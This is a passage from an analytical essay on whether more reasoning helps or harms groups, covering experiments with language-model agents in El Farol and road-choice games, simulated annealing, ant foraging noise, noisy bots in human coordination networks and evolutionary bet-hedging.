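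In this case, better reasoning by every agent makes the group better off. Marsili and colleagues conclude that agents at a Nash equilibrium differ from those in the ordinary minority game in allowing for their own effect on the total, not in whether they reason by deduction or learn from experience. The harm in these models comes mainly from agents responding alike to the same information. More elaborate prediction makes the harm worse when every agent adopts it without properly accounting for the others, as the 100 forecasting programs did.

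Perfect rationality would not guarantee a good result either. Like the eighteen commuters, 101 perfectly rational agents would have too many equilibria to choose from, and if nothing distinguished them, all they could do is toss coins. Savit and colleagues' simple agents did better than that at *m* = 6 because they had different strategies. But perfectly rational agents could also use such differences. If each had a different number from 1 to 101, and each expected the even numbers to choose option 0 and the odd numbers option 1, none could gain by switching, and the 50 even-numbered agents would win every time.

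## Do populations of AI agents do worse when their members reason more?

Agents in the minority game follow whichever strategy has the best score and never consider how the others reason. Language models can write out such considerations before they choose, so they allow a more direct test of whether reasoning harms a group. In several experiments from 2026, groups of language models had to share a limited resource, and two of the papers conclude that more intelligent agents can make the group worse off. Only one experiment compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and it found that reasoning helped one model but harmed another.

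### Seven agents and a charging station

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents competing for a resource that can serve *C* of them at a time, with *C* ranging from 1 to 6. For example, the agents could be electric cars, each deciding whether to drive to a station with *C* chargers. If no more than *C* cars turn up, those that went gain a point and those that stayed away lose one. If more turn up, the station overloads and the scores reverse.

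Each agent runs on a small language model with 124 to 410 million parameters. The model receives a list of recent turnouts, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. A separate program adds up the probabilities the model gives to turnouts within capacity. If the total is 70%, an agent that fully trusts its model has a 70% chance of going, and one that fully distrusts it has a 30% chance. Other agents fall in between.

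Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Identical agents go with a fixed probability of *C*/*N*, where *N* is the number of agents.
2. Agents with identical models adjust their trust in the forecasts as they gain experience.
3. Agents have different models and always trust them fully.
4. Agents have different models and adjust their trust.
5. Agents do the same as at level 4, and a further program groups those with similar levels of trust into "tribes" that influence their members.

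When *C* was 3 or less, level 1 overloaded the resource least often and level 2 most often. When *C* was 4 or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overload when capacity was plentiful. The order reversed at a *C*/*N* of about 0.5, and it also reversed there in groups of 11 and 15.

But level 1 has an advantage unrelated to its simplicity. Its agents go with the probability that makes the average turnout equal *C*, while the other agents never learn what *C* is. The program that converts forecasts into probabilities does use *C*, but at levels 4 and 5 this initially makes little difference, because the agents start evenly spread between full trust and full distrust. If all the models gave the same forecast, the trusting and distrusting agents would offset each other and the expected turnout would be 3.5, whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that turnout at level 5 stayed at about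 3 to 4 even when there was room for more.

Seven agents that ignored everything and tossed fair coins would produce a similar reversal:

| Capacity *C* | Overload if each agent goes with probability *C*/7 | Overload if each agent tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coin-tossers overtake the calibrated agents between *C* = 3 and *C* = 4, where levels 4 and 5 also overtake level 1. At *C* = 1, level 5 overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% for coin tosses. The reversal is therefore poor evidence about sophistication, since it appears whenever one group adjusts its turnout to capacity and the other keeps sending about half its members. A group can also avoid overload while underusing the resource. With six chargers and a turnout of three or four, two or three stand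 idle.

Comparing levels 4 and 5 is more informative, because neither uses the *C*/*N* rule. Tribes reduced overload when capacity was scarce and slightly increased it when capacity was plentiful. Each group of agents that move together adds to the fluctuation in turnout roughly in proportion to the square of its size. The usual split into tribes of three, three and one gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, while a single herd of seven gives 7² = 49. However, a program outside the models forms the tribes. The models don't reason further about the other agents at any level, because they only predict the next digit.

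Johnson also found that some agents did very well while the group failed. At *C* = 1, the trusting agents at level 5 won 84% of rounds. But the agents that stay away win in an overloaded round, so an agent that never used the resource would have won about as often.

Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two chargers to give all the cars the same cheap software. The software would need to be given the ratio of chargers to cars, because identical agents that had to learn how often to go, as at level 2, did worst. Johnson co-founded a consultancy on AI deployment but says it did not fund the research.

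### Larger models at the bar

Johnson cites an experiment with commercial models to show that his result is not confined to small ones. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents play a version of the El Farol game with the same scoring. These agents knew both *N* and *C*. They saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds and gave a brief reason for each choice.

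Mori and Johnson compared the agents with a random benchmark in which each agent goes to the bar with probability *C*/*N*, the bar's capacity divided by the number of agents. With three agents and room for one, that probability is ⅓. The probability that nobody goes is (⅔)³ = 8/27, and the probability that exactly one agent goes is 3 × ⅓ × (⅔)² = 12/27. In the remaining 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9%, two or three agents go and overload the bar. With four agents and room for two, each goes with probability ½. Three go in 4 of the 16 equally likely outcomes and all four go in one, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%.

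In groups of four sharing a bar with room for two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overcrowded it in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models find similar patterns in the attendance record and therefore act alike.

They also acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Their 43 runs differed in several respects at once, including the agents' assigned personalities and the method of adding randomness, and they give no confidence intervals for the two overload rates. Personality alone had a far larger effect than model size. When three agents on large models competed for one place, overload was 25% if the instructions described them all as cautious and 89% if they described them all as optimists. A somewhat different mix of personalities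 could therefore explain the whole gap of about 19 points between large and small models.

Another of Mori and Johnson's results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. When they sorted the agents by behaviour, 19 of the 20 agents on large models in groups of four fell into a category whose members took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. A bar with room for two agents is overloaded only when at least three of the four go. If that happens in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least ¾ × 72.5%, or 54%, of rounds. If both results come from the same runs, one of them is probably wrong.

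Model size is an imperfect measure of reasoning ability. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20 and earns a bonus for naming exactly one less than the opponent. The distance between the models' choices and people's fell from 0.637 for a model with 4 billion parameters to 0.062 for one with 32 billion. On another outcome, larger models were less like people, and the direction of the effect of size differed even between model families from the same laboratory.

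### What selfish agents would do

Mori and Johnson's random benchmark is a sensible target for an operator who wants to fill the bar without overloading it too often. But the researchers told the agents to maximise their own points, and a perfectly rational agent with that goal would not follow the benchmark.

Suppose there is room for one agent and each of the other two goes with probability ⅓. The third agent wins by going if both of the others stay away (probability 4/9), and wins by staying away only if both of them go (probability 1/9). Every agent therefore has a reason to go more often. The two probabilities become equal when everyone goes half the time, and the bar then overloads in 50% of rounds, compared with 25.9% when everyone goes a third of the time.

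By the same calculation, four agents with room for two would each go with a probability of about 65%, and overload would occur about 57% of the time. The smaller models' overload rate of 53.8% is therefore close to what perfectly rational, selfish agents would produce if they chose independently and all went with the same probability, even though it looks like a failure beside the random benchmark of 31.25%.

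The game has other Nash equilibria. If two agents always go and two never do, the bar never overloads, and neither agent at home could win by going. If three always go and one never does, the bar overloads every time. None of the three can gain by staying home, because attendance would then fall to two and staying home would lose. Overload rates of 0%, 57% and 100% are all compatible with perfect rationality, so a high rate does not show that the agents reason badly or too well.

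Results also differ across versions of the bar problem. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) reports a simulation in which 20 agents shared a space and could talk to one another. The agents formed social groups, and attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's threshold. The simulation did not compare models of different sizes, so it doesn't test the claim that larger ones do worse.

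### A warning about other drivers

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) kept the model fixed and varied the text it was given. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, each chose between two identical roads 59 times, after a random first day. A trip takes 20 + 80*n*/50 minutes, where *n* is the number of agents on that road. Every trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly, but the average rises to 60.8 minutes if each agent tosses a coin, because chance makes the split uneven.

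Each agent saw its own last five trips and, in most conditions, a daily message. With no message, trips averaged 96 minutes in the median run, because nearly all the agents changed roads every morning. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. All 29 then switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 on the same road. A report of the previous day's travel times on both roads lowered the average to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road lowered it to 64.

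Ezaki and colleagues then added one sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, which might congest the recommended road. The average rose to 95 minutes. In all ten runs, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

This crowded state is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent on the crowded road could save time by switching alone. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched would be the fourth on the other road and need 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving about 69. The agents were told in their instructions that a trip takes about 100 minutes if almost everyone uses the same road, so they could have inferred from a string of 95-minute trips that the other road was nearly empty.

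In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion. These statements may not reflect how a model reaches its choice, but they fit what the agents did. Each agent behaved as if the others would follow the tip, although the others had read the same warning and were reasoning the same way. The computer programs that all tried to outwit the crowd made the same mistake when each treated the rest as naive. When Ezaki and colleagues added the previous day's travel times to the warning, the average travel time fell only to 86 minutes.

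The same anticipation helped when only a minority of agents received the warning. In groups of 20, some agents received it while the rest saw only travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes when nobody was warned, 65 when five agents were, 80 when fifteen were and 95 when all were. Unwarned agents tended to crowd onto the road that had been faster the day before, and a few warned agents evened out the traffic by taking the other road.

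### Switching reasoning on

In these first runs, the models answered without first reasoning through the problem. Ezaki and colleagues later repeated the experiment with reasoning switched on. With GPT-5.4 mini, this clearly helped the agents who received the warning. Their average trip fell from 91.5 minutes to 70.0 with low reasoning and 74.7 with medium, and they no longer settled on one road. In all ten pairs of runs, trips were still longer with the warning than with the bare tip.

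GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did worse with reasoning. Without it, the average was 67.8 minutes after the tip and 78.4 after the tip and warning. With reasoning at its default medium setting, the averages were 92.4 and 89.5, and the agents stuck to one road in all ten runs. They avoided the recommended road even without the warning. In one run with only the tip, 88% of their stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning.

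The results for GPT-6 Luna are the best evidence here that more reasoning can harm a group, although they come from only five runs in each condition. They also depend partly on the instructions, which always asked agents to consider how others might react. This may have encouraged them to reason one step ahead and stop. Each further step would reverse an agent's choice, but all fifty agents would still choose the same road if they stopped after the same number of steps.

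The warning affected two other models in the same direction but less strongly. With reasoning off, it lengthened the average trip by about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only about a quarter of their agents had taken the recommended road after the tip alone. The warning halved that share, but it also made the agents' choices steadier from day to day, which offset much of the resulting delay.

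### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes with the report of travel times and 61.8 minutes with the tip and warning, almost exactly the 62.0 minutes that coin tosses would give a group of that size. Groups of 20 agents on GPT-5.4 mini averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

The people reasoned in different ways. Of the 119 who received the warning and described their usual response, 38 said they took the faster-looking road and 47 said they took the other one because they expected people to switch. People who often followed the tip in the first half of the game usually did so in the second (correlation 0.81), while the agents were less consistent (0.23). Opposite responses to the same message can keep a group balanced, as in the minority game. But the experiment doesn't show that this is why people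 did better, since they were also paid for short trips and their instructions did not ask them to anticipate other drivers.

In mixed groups, people responded to the agents' mistake by taking the less crowded road. With 15 agents and 5 people, the share of people doing so rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. People's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. If all 15 agents take one road and all 5 people take the other, the formula gives trips of 80 and 40 minutes, so the people did nearly as well as they could given the agents' behaviour. They did not need to know how many players were AI to do this, since people in groups with only 5 agents among 20 players guessed on average that 63% were AI.

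These better choices also helped the agents, who would have averaged about 96 minutes in a group of their own. Reasoning well about what the other players actually do therefore helped both the people who did it and everyone else on the roads.

### The right idea and the same answer

Groups of AI agents can do worse without any change in how they reason. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters, play six games. Every agent saw a summary of the group's last result, and the researchers varied how many other agents' past choices it could also see. Seeing more choices tended to leave the group worse off in an El Farol game and in two games that reward agents for letting others contribute to a common fund. It helped or made no difference in games where the agents'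 interests largely coincided. The El Farol result comes from only one game and one model, but since the model never changed, greater reasoning ability can't explain the decline.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models differ when they should. People and 16 language models were asked to name something, such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. Some were rewarded for giving the same answer as another player, and others for giving a different one. When rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. When rewarded for differing, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

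The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure. But if two copies look for an obscure letter and both settle on Q, they fail. If they picked letters at random, they would agree only 3.8% of the time. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies differed more often when they first had to list many valid answers and then choose one at random. Pairing different models also reduced agreement. Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy changed what it wrote about the other player but had little effect on the results.

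A perfectly rational agent that knew its opponent reasoned exactly as it did would choose at random here. These models don't meet that standard, even when their explanations are sound, because they reach the same answer from the right idea.

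## How can random mistakes and ignored constraints help a search?

Picking letters at random helps two copies of a program avoid choosing the same letter. Randomness can also help a program working alone search for the best of many configurations when it can change its configuration only a little at a time.

### Getting off a local peak

An agent that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a low peak of its fitness landscape. Simulated annealing, which Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi introduced in 1983, is a way to escape. The program proposes small random changes and accepts any that improve the score. It accepts a change that lowers the score by *d* with probability *e*<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>, where *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the search.

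Suppose a factory has three possible timetables, A, B and C, with scores of 5, 3 and 9. The only way from A to C is through B, so a program that accepts only improvements never leaves A. An annealing program has to accept a loss of 2 to leave A and a loss of 6 to leave C.

| Temperature | Chance of accepting the step from A to B | Chance of accepting the step from C to B | Long-run share of time at C |
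|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.0006% | 99.97% |

At a temperature of 2, the program leaves A after about three proposals on average, but it keeps leaving C too. At 0.5, it almost never leaves C, but it takes about 55 proposals to leave A. Starting at a high temperature and lowering it slowly lets the program leave A quickly early on and stay at C later.

If a landscape has only one peak, accepting worse steps wastes time. Cooling too fast can leave the program on a poor peak. Mathematicians have proved that sufficiently slow cooling almost certainly ends at the best configuration, but cooling that slowly would usually take longer than checking every configuration. In practice, people use annealing to find good solutions, with no guarantee of finding the best one.

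### Teams that ignore one another

A search can also accept worse steps without any randomness. Suppose one team designs an aircraft's engine and another designs its wing, and each team has an old design and a new one.

| Engine | Wing | Engine team's score | Wing team's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| New | Old | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Old | New | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| New | New | 7 | 6 | 13 |

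A manager who changes one part at a time, and only when the total score improves, keeps both old designs. But if each team considers only its own score, the engine team adopts the new engine, which raises its score by one point and lowers the wing team's by three. The wing team then adopts the new wing, the total rises to 13, and neither team wants to change back.

*Divide to Coordinate* (Kauffman, Macready and Dickinson, 1994) studied this kind of division on a larger scale. It reported that dividing a problem with many conflicting constraints among parts that each optimise selfishly can improve the performance of the whole. In one version, the elements form a grid divided into square "patches", and each element's contribution depends on its own state and those of *K* neighbours. A patch accepts a change that improves its own total, regardless of the effect on other patches.

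No single patch size is best for every problem. When each element affects only a few others, treating the whole grid as one patch works well. As *K* increases, patches of intermediate size do better than the undivided grid. If the patches are too small, almost every change disturbs a neighbouring patch, whose own changes then disturb others, so the system may never settle. If they are too large, the system soon freezes on a poor local peak. Kauffman and colleagues found that the best divisions often lie near the transition between order and chaos. As with the agents that Kauffman and Johnsen (1991) placed on linked landscapes, improvements in one patch change what is best for the others.

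Larger patches ignore a smaller share of the constraints. If each element affects only the four next to it, the harm that a patch ignores occurs along its border. All the elements of a two-by-two patch are on its border, compared with 36 of the 100 elements in a ten-by-ten patch.

Ignoring harm to others doesn't always lead to a better result, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, Marengo and Dosi also conclude that a decentralised organisation is very unlikely ever to find the best solution to a problem whose parts depend heavily on one another. This is compatible with Kauffman's result, because patches can beat an undivided search that takes one small step at a time and still miss the best configuration. A manager who compared all four aircraft would choose the two new designs immediately.

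### Ants that lose the trail

An ant that finds food recruits nestmates to it, but many of them don't arrive. In *Tetramorium impurum*, only about 10–20% of recruits are at the food, while the rest explore the surrounding area. In *Les erreurs dans la communication chez les fourmis* (1981), Deneubourg, Verhaeghe and Pasteels asked whether such errors could benefit the colony.

In one mathematical model of ant foraging, a fixed amount of food is divided among several sources on an arc around the nest. The colony first recruits to the middle source, and recruits scatter around it in a bell curve. Those that miss it either get lost or discover another source and start recruiting to it. The colony collected all the food fastest with an intermediate amount of scatter, and the best amount fell as food became more plentiful. Less accurate ants did better than more accurate ones when the food was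 spread among many sources, but worse when there were few.

A simpler example shows why there is a best amount of error. Suppose 100 ants forage for two hours, and each brings back one unit of food an hour from a known source. A source twice as good lies in one of 50 other places. An ant that strays during the first hour checks one of these places at random and brings back nothing that hour. If any ant finds the better source, the whole colony uses it in the second hour.

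If no ant strays, the colony collects 200 units in two hours. If 35 stray, they have a 51% chance of finding the better source. The colony then collects 65 units in the first hour and an average of 151 in the second, for an expected total of 216, the most it can expect from random straying. If all 100 stray, the expected total is only 187. If there were 200 places to check instead of 50, any straying would reduce the expected total.

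Errors should be more useful when food sources change. A scent trail attracts ants that add more scent, so a colony can become stuck on a source that is no longer the best. In one experiment, colonies of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, could not switch from a poor feeder to a richer one that appeared later. Dussutour, Beekman and colleagues found that colonies of the big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, could choose the better of two sources even when conditions changed (*Noise improves collective decision-making by ants in dynamic environments*, 2009). Using a mathematical model, they attribute this partly to noise in the ants' decisions.

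The ants' success alone doesn't show that noise was responsible, because other mechanisms can keep a colony flexible without requiring ants to make mistakes. Big-headed ants also appear to lay a long-lasting trail while exploring and a shorter-lasting, more attractive one while exploiting food, and a trail that fades quickly makes it easier to switch. In *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012) found that crowding at a feeder counteracted the pull of the trail in black garden ants and kept the colony flexible.

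The best amount of noise depends on how quickly the environment changes. Meyer (2017) showed this in *Optimal information transfer and stochastic resonance in collective decision making* for a general class of models that includes foraging ants. Noise has to be strong enough to move the group away from an outdated choice, but not so strong that the group abandons a good choice between changes. Physicists call this effect stochastic resonance, in which noise can help a signal cause a switch that the signal is too weak to cause by itself.

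Meyer, Ansorge and Nakagaki (2017), in *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*, used a model to predict the same effect in a slime mould, a single-celled organism that connects food sources with tubes and avoids bright light. In their proposed experiment, the slime mould has two equally long paths under flashing lamps, and one path is dark more of the time. In the model, it can identify the safer path with a suitable amount of noise, but fails without any. The researchers had not yet tested this prediction on the organism.

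*Diverse Stochasticity Leads a Colony of Ants to Optimal Foraging* (2018) found that the best simulated colonies combined ants that followed trails almost perfectly with ants that made more errors. The best level of randomness for the second group was either mild or strong, depending on how the food supply changed. The accurate ants can keep exploiting a known food source while the others look for a new one.

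### Noisy programs among people

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) provides the best experimental evidence that added randomness can help a human group. Each group in the study had 20 positions in a network. Players chose green, orange or purple, and the group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could see only their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes and earned a larger bonus the sooner the group succeeded.

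Such a group can get stuck even though everyone is choosing sensibly. Suppose Ann and Bob are neighbours, both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Ann will match one neighbour whatever colour she picks, and so will Bob. But if Ann's orange neighbour turns purple for no good reason, Ann can turn orange and end the conflict with Bob. The neighbour's change may cause a new conflict elsewhere, but that one may be easier to resolve.

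Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the people with bots. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot chose the colour least common among its neighbours, or kept its own colour if that was already one of the least common. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers placed the bots at the positions with the most neighbours, at those with the fewest, or at random positions.

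Groups made up entirely of people solved 20 of 30 networks, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots with 10% noise held the best-connected positions, each making about four random choices a minute, groups solved 17 of 20 networks and the median time fell to 103 seconds. The improvement was greatest on networks with few possible solutions.

Bots with no noise reduced the total number of conflicts but prolonged the ones that no single player could resolve. They also made the people around them less likely to try an apparently bad colour. Bots with 30% noise, or about 12 random choices a minute, increased the total number of conflicts and unsettled players throughout the network. At 10% noise, well-connected people experimented more and poorly connected people less, and the improvement extended to pairs of people with no direct link to a bot. In a further experiment, telling people which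 players were bots made no detectable difference.

Only one of the nine combinations of noise and position differed significantly from the all-human groups (p = 0.015). If the bots had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 13%. A test of all the groups together found differences among them (p = 0.024), so the effect is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. In an accompanying commentary, the economist Simon Gächter suggested using the same approach to find the right amount and location of noise in other networks. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (2021) extended the work to artificial agents solving similar puzzles.

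Shirado and Christakis also compared the noisy bots with a benchmark that used knowledge of the whole network by fixing three well-connected positions at colours from a known solution. Groups with these fixed positions did no better than groups with noisy bots (p = 0.675), although 20 groups of each kind are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The benchmark also used very little of the available knowledge, since telling all 20 players their colours from a complete solution would have solved the network at once.

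### Rewarding novelty

In the colour game, the bots tried to reduce conflicts most of the time. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley removed the goal from the search. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the search favoured robots that finished closest to the exit. The other, called novelty search, favoured robots that finished far from where other robots had, including many from earlier generations.

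In the harder of the two mazes, dead ends lay close to the exit in straight-line distance, while the correct route first led away from it. The search for the exit succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39. Novelty search rewarded robots for reaching new places, so once robots had covered one dead end, it rewarded only those that went elsewhere.

Randomness doesn't explain this success, since only 4 of 40 runs succeeded when Lehman and Stanley chose each generation's parents at random. Like the other versions, novelty search uses chance to produce new robots, but it selects among them systematically and keeps a record of where earlier robots went.

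Novelty search also needs a space that it can explore in a reasonable time. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering off in endless directions, and both methods succeeded in only a few per cent of runs. The results also depend on what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley compared the robots' final positions, which are relevant to getting through a maze. Rewarding new patterns of wheel movement might have produced robots that moved their wheels in many different ways but made no progress through the maze.

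### Vaccination and overreaction

Random choices have a different role in *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (Charalambous, 2025), which simulates 500 people. Each season, they decide whether to get vaccinated, and a disease then spreads through their network of contacts. People who rely on learning alone compare the average payoffs of the two choices over recent seasons. If the average payoff is higher for vaccination by *D*, a person gets vaccinated with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*D*/*k*</sup>), where a higher *k* means more randomness. For example, if *D* is 0.2, the probability is 88% when *k* is 0.1 and 60% when *k* is 0.5.

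Infections were lowest at an intermediate *k*. People barely responded to the risk when their choices were too random, but with too little randomness they swung between vaccinating in large numbers and relying on others to vaccinate, which led to repeated outbreaks. As in the minority game, some randomness kept people from all reacting at once. Everyone had the same *k*, so the randomness was spread across the whole population.

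The paper calls people with a low *k* highly rational, but they are only highly responsive to past payoffs. A perfectly rational person would also consider what others were about to do. Some improvements in decision-making reduced infections. For example, people who remembered four seasons had smaller outbreaks than those who remembered one or two. Letting people consider social norms (what others did and approved of) also removed the swings and generally reduced infections. Randomness is therefore one of several remedies for the overreaction.

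The costs the paper reports, 1 for vaccination and 0.1 for infection, are also a problem. With these costs, vaccination has a payoff of 0 and going without always has a payoff of at least 0.9. People who considered only payoffs would never have a reason to get vaccinated, so they could not swing back and forth. More randomness would just bring the vaccination rate closer to half. The reported pattern makes more sense if the two costs are reversed, because vaccination is then the better choice whenever the risk of infection is above 10%. Even so, the fewest infections would not necessarily mean the highest welfare, since vaccination also has a cost.

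### Exploring on purpose

A rational searcher can explore deliberately, so she doesn't need mistakes to find something new. In the example of the colony with a better food source in one of 50 places, the 35 random strays have only a 51% chance of finding the source because several may check the same place. If the colony instead sent one scout to each place, it would be certain to find the source. It would collect 50 units in the first hour and 200 in the second, for a total of 250, compared with 216 for the best amount of random straying. Some animals seem to explore deliberately. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* lists deliberate exploration by individuals, alongside random behaviour, among the ways animal groups escape from poor choices.

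The objection is correct, but planned exploration requires more information. The colony would have to know which places were worth checking and ensure that no two scouts went to the same one. Random straying requires no such plan. The right amount of straying still depends on how much food there is and how it is distributed, so natural selection or a designer has to adjust it to the environment.

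With unlimited computation and a known landscape, a perfectly rational agent could compare every configuration. This is easy for the two aircraft teams' four combinations, but 100 parts with two designs each have about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, which is too many to compare. Someone who chooses simulated annealing for such a problem explores on purpose, because she decides how often the program accepts a worse step and when it stops.

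A player in the colour game might also have good reason to behave like a noisy bot. She sees only her neighbours, and avoiding their colours earns her nothing until the whole network is solved. If everyone nearby has stopped changing colour and the game is still going, the group is probably stuck. Her best choice may then be to try a colour that creates a conflict for a few seconds.

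## Does natural selection favour choices that look irrational?

Ants that stray and bots that pick a random colour can help a group find something better. Random choices can also help when there is nothing better to find, because they keep a family line from depending entirely on one outcome.

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) describes animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Each animal chooses once, and its offspring inherit its way of choosing. In a sunny year, a valley nest produces three offspring and a plateau nest produces none. In a rainy year the valley floods, so a valley nest produces none and a plateau nest produces three. Three years in four are sunny, and all the animals have the same weather, which they can't predict.

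An animal has the most offspring on average if it always nests in the valley (0.75 × 3 = 2.25). But a lineage whose members all do this dies out in the first rainy year. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run puts 75% of its nests in the valley and 25% on the plateau. Psychologists call this probability matching, because the frequency of each choice matches the probability that it is right.

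### Why the average misleads

Populations grow by multiplication. With 75% of its nests in the valley, a lineage multiplies by 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 in a sunny year and by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 in a rainy one. Over three sunny years and one rainy year, it grows by a factor of 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 0.75, or about 8.5. A steady factor of about 1.71 a year, the geometric mean of the four yearly factors, would give the same result.

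| Share of nests in the valley | Average offspring per animal | Growth over three sunny years and one rainy year | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.10 | 5.9 | 1.56 |
| 75% | 1.88 | 8.5 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 5.1 | 1.50 |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so over many years the average logarithm of the growth factor approaches its expected value. If a share *f* of the nests is in the valley, that value is 0.75 ln(3*f*) + 0.25 ln(3(1 − *f*)), which is highest when *f* is 0.75.

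The ordinary average is higher for valley-only lineages because a few of them are extremely lucky. After 13 years, a valley-only lineage that began with ten animals has an expected size of about 379,000, more than ten times that of a matching lineage. But it has only a 2.4% chance of surviving that long, and if it does, it has 15.9 million members.

Brennan and Lo's simulation included such a run of luck. The valley-only lineage grew to 15.9 million by generation 13 and died out one generation later, while the matching lineage reached 174 million by generation 25. The second figure overstates how well matching does. The lineages seem to have had separate weather, because the matching one more than doubled in the generation when the valley nesters drowned. The matching lineage also had only two or three rainy years, when about six would be normal. With typical weather it would have grown to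 about 7 million, but the mathematical result doesn't depend on the simulation.

Biologists call this kind of strategy bet-hedging. *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) defines a bet-hedger as a strategy that has fewer offspring on average than its rival but outcompetes it because its results vary less. The lineage does just as well if a quarter of its members are born with a fixed preference for the plateau, so individual animals don't have to choose at random.

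### When hedging pays

Exact matching is best only in special cases, such as this one, where a wrong choice leaves no offspring. If a nest in the wrong place still produced half an offspring on average, the best share of nests in the valley would be 85%. If it produced one, the best share would be 100%.

The risk must also be shared across nests. Suppose instead that the weather at each nest is independent. In a large population, about 75% of valley nests then succeed every year, so a valley-only lineage grows by a factor of 2.25 a year. A matching lineage grows by only 1.875 and falls behind by a factor of six in ten years. Brennan and Lo therefore expect selection to favour seemingly irrational randomness when the same event strikes everyone, and ordinary maximising when risks are separate.

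The geometric mean describes large lineages over long periods. A lineage with a single member is more likely to survive its first year if that animal nests in the valley (75%) than if it chooses by matching (62.5%). *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* uses simulations to argue more generally that a higher geometric-mean fitness does not always mean a higher probability of long-term survival.

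Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, argue that matching requires no competition between groups, although it may look like a sacrifice for the group because each animal accepts fewer expected offspring. Animals that share a risk and a rule prosper or disappear together. Matching therefore doesn't break down as silence does in the prisoner's dilemma. A mutant that always nests in the valley has more offspring in sunny years, but its descendants inherit the rule and drown in the first rainy year.

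A good forecast would be much better than matching. Animals that always knew the weather would triple their numbers every year, so forecasting would be worthwhile even if it reduced each animal's offspring by up to 1.29. In an extension of their model, Brennan and Lo assume that intelligence also reduces the number of offspring, and selection stops increasing intelligence once this reduction outweighs the benefit. They call the result satisficing, but this level of intelligence maximises growth, so it is closer to bounded optimality than to Simon's example of a seller with an acceptable price.

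### Guessing which light will flash

People also match probabilities in the laboratory, even though it makes their guesses less accurate. In a typical experiment, a light flashes on the left two-thirds of the time and on the right one-third, in random order. Someone who always guesses left is right 67% of the time. *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* (Feher da Silva and Baldo, 2012) reports that adults tend to guess left about two-thirds of the time instead, which makes them right only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time.

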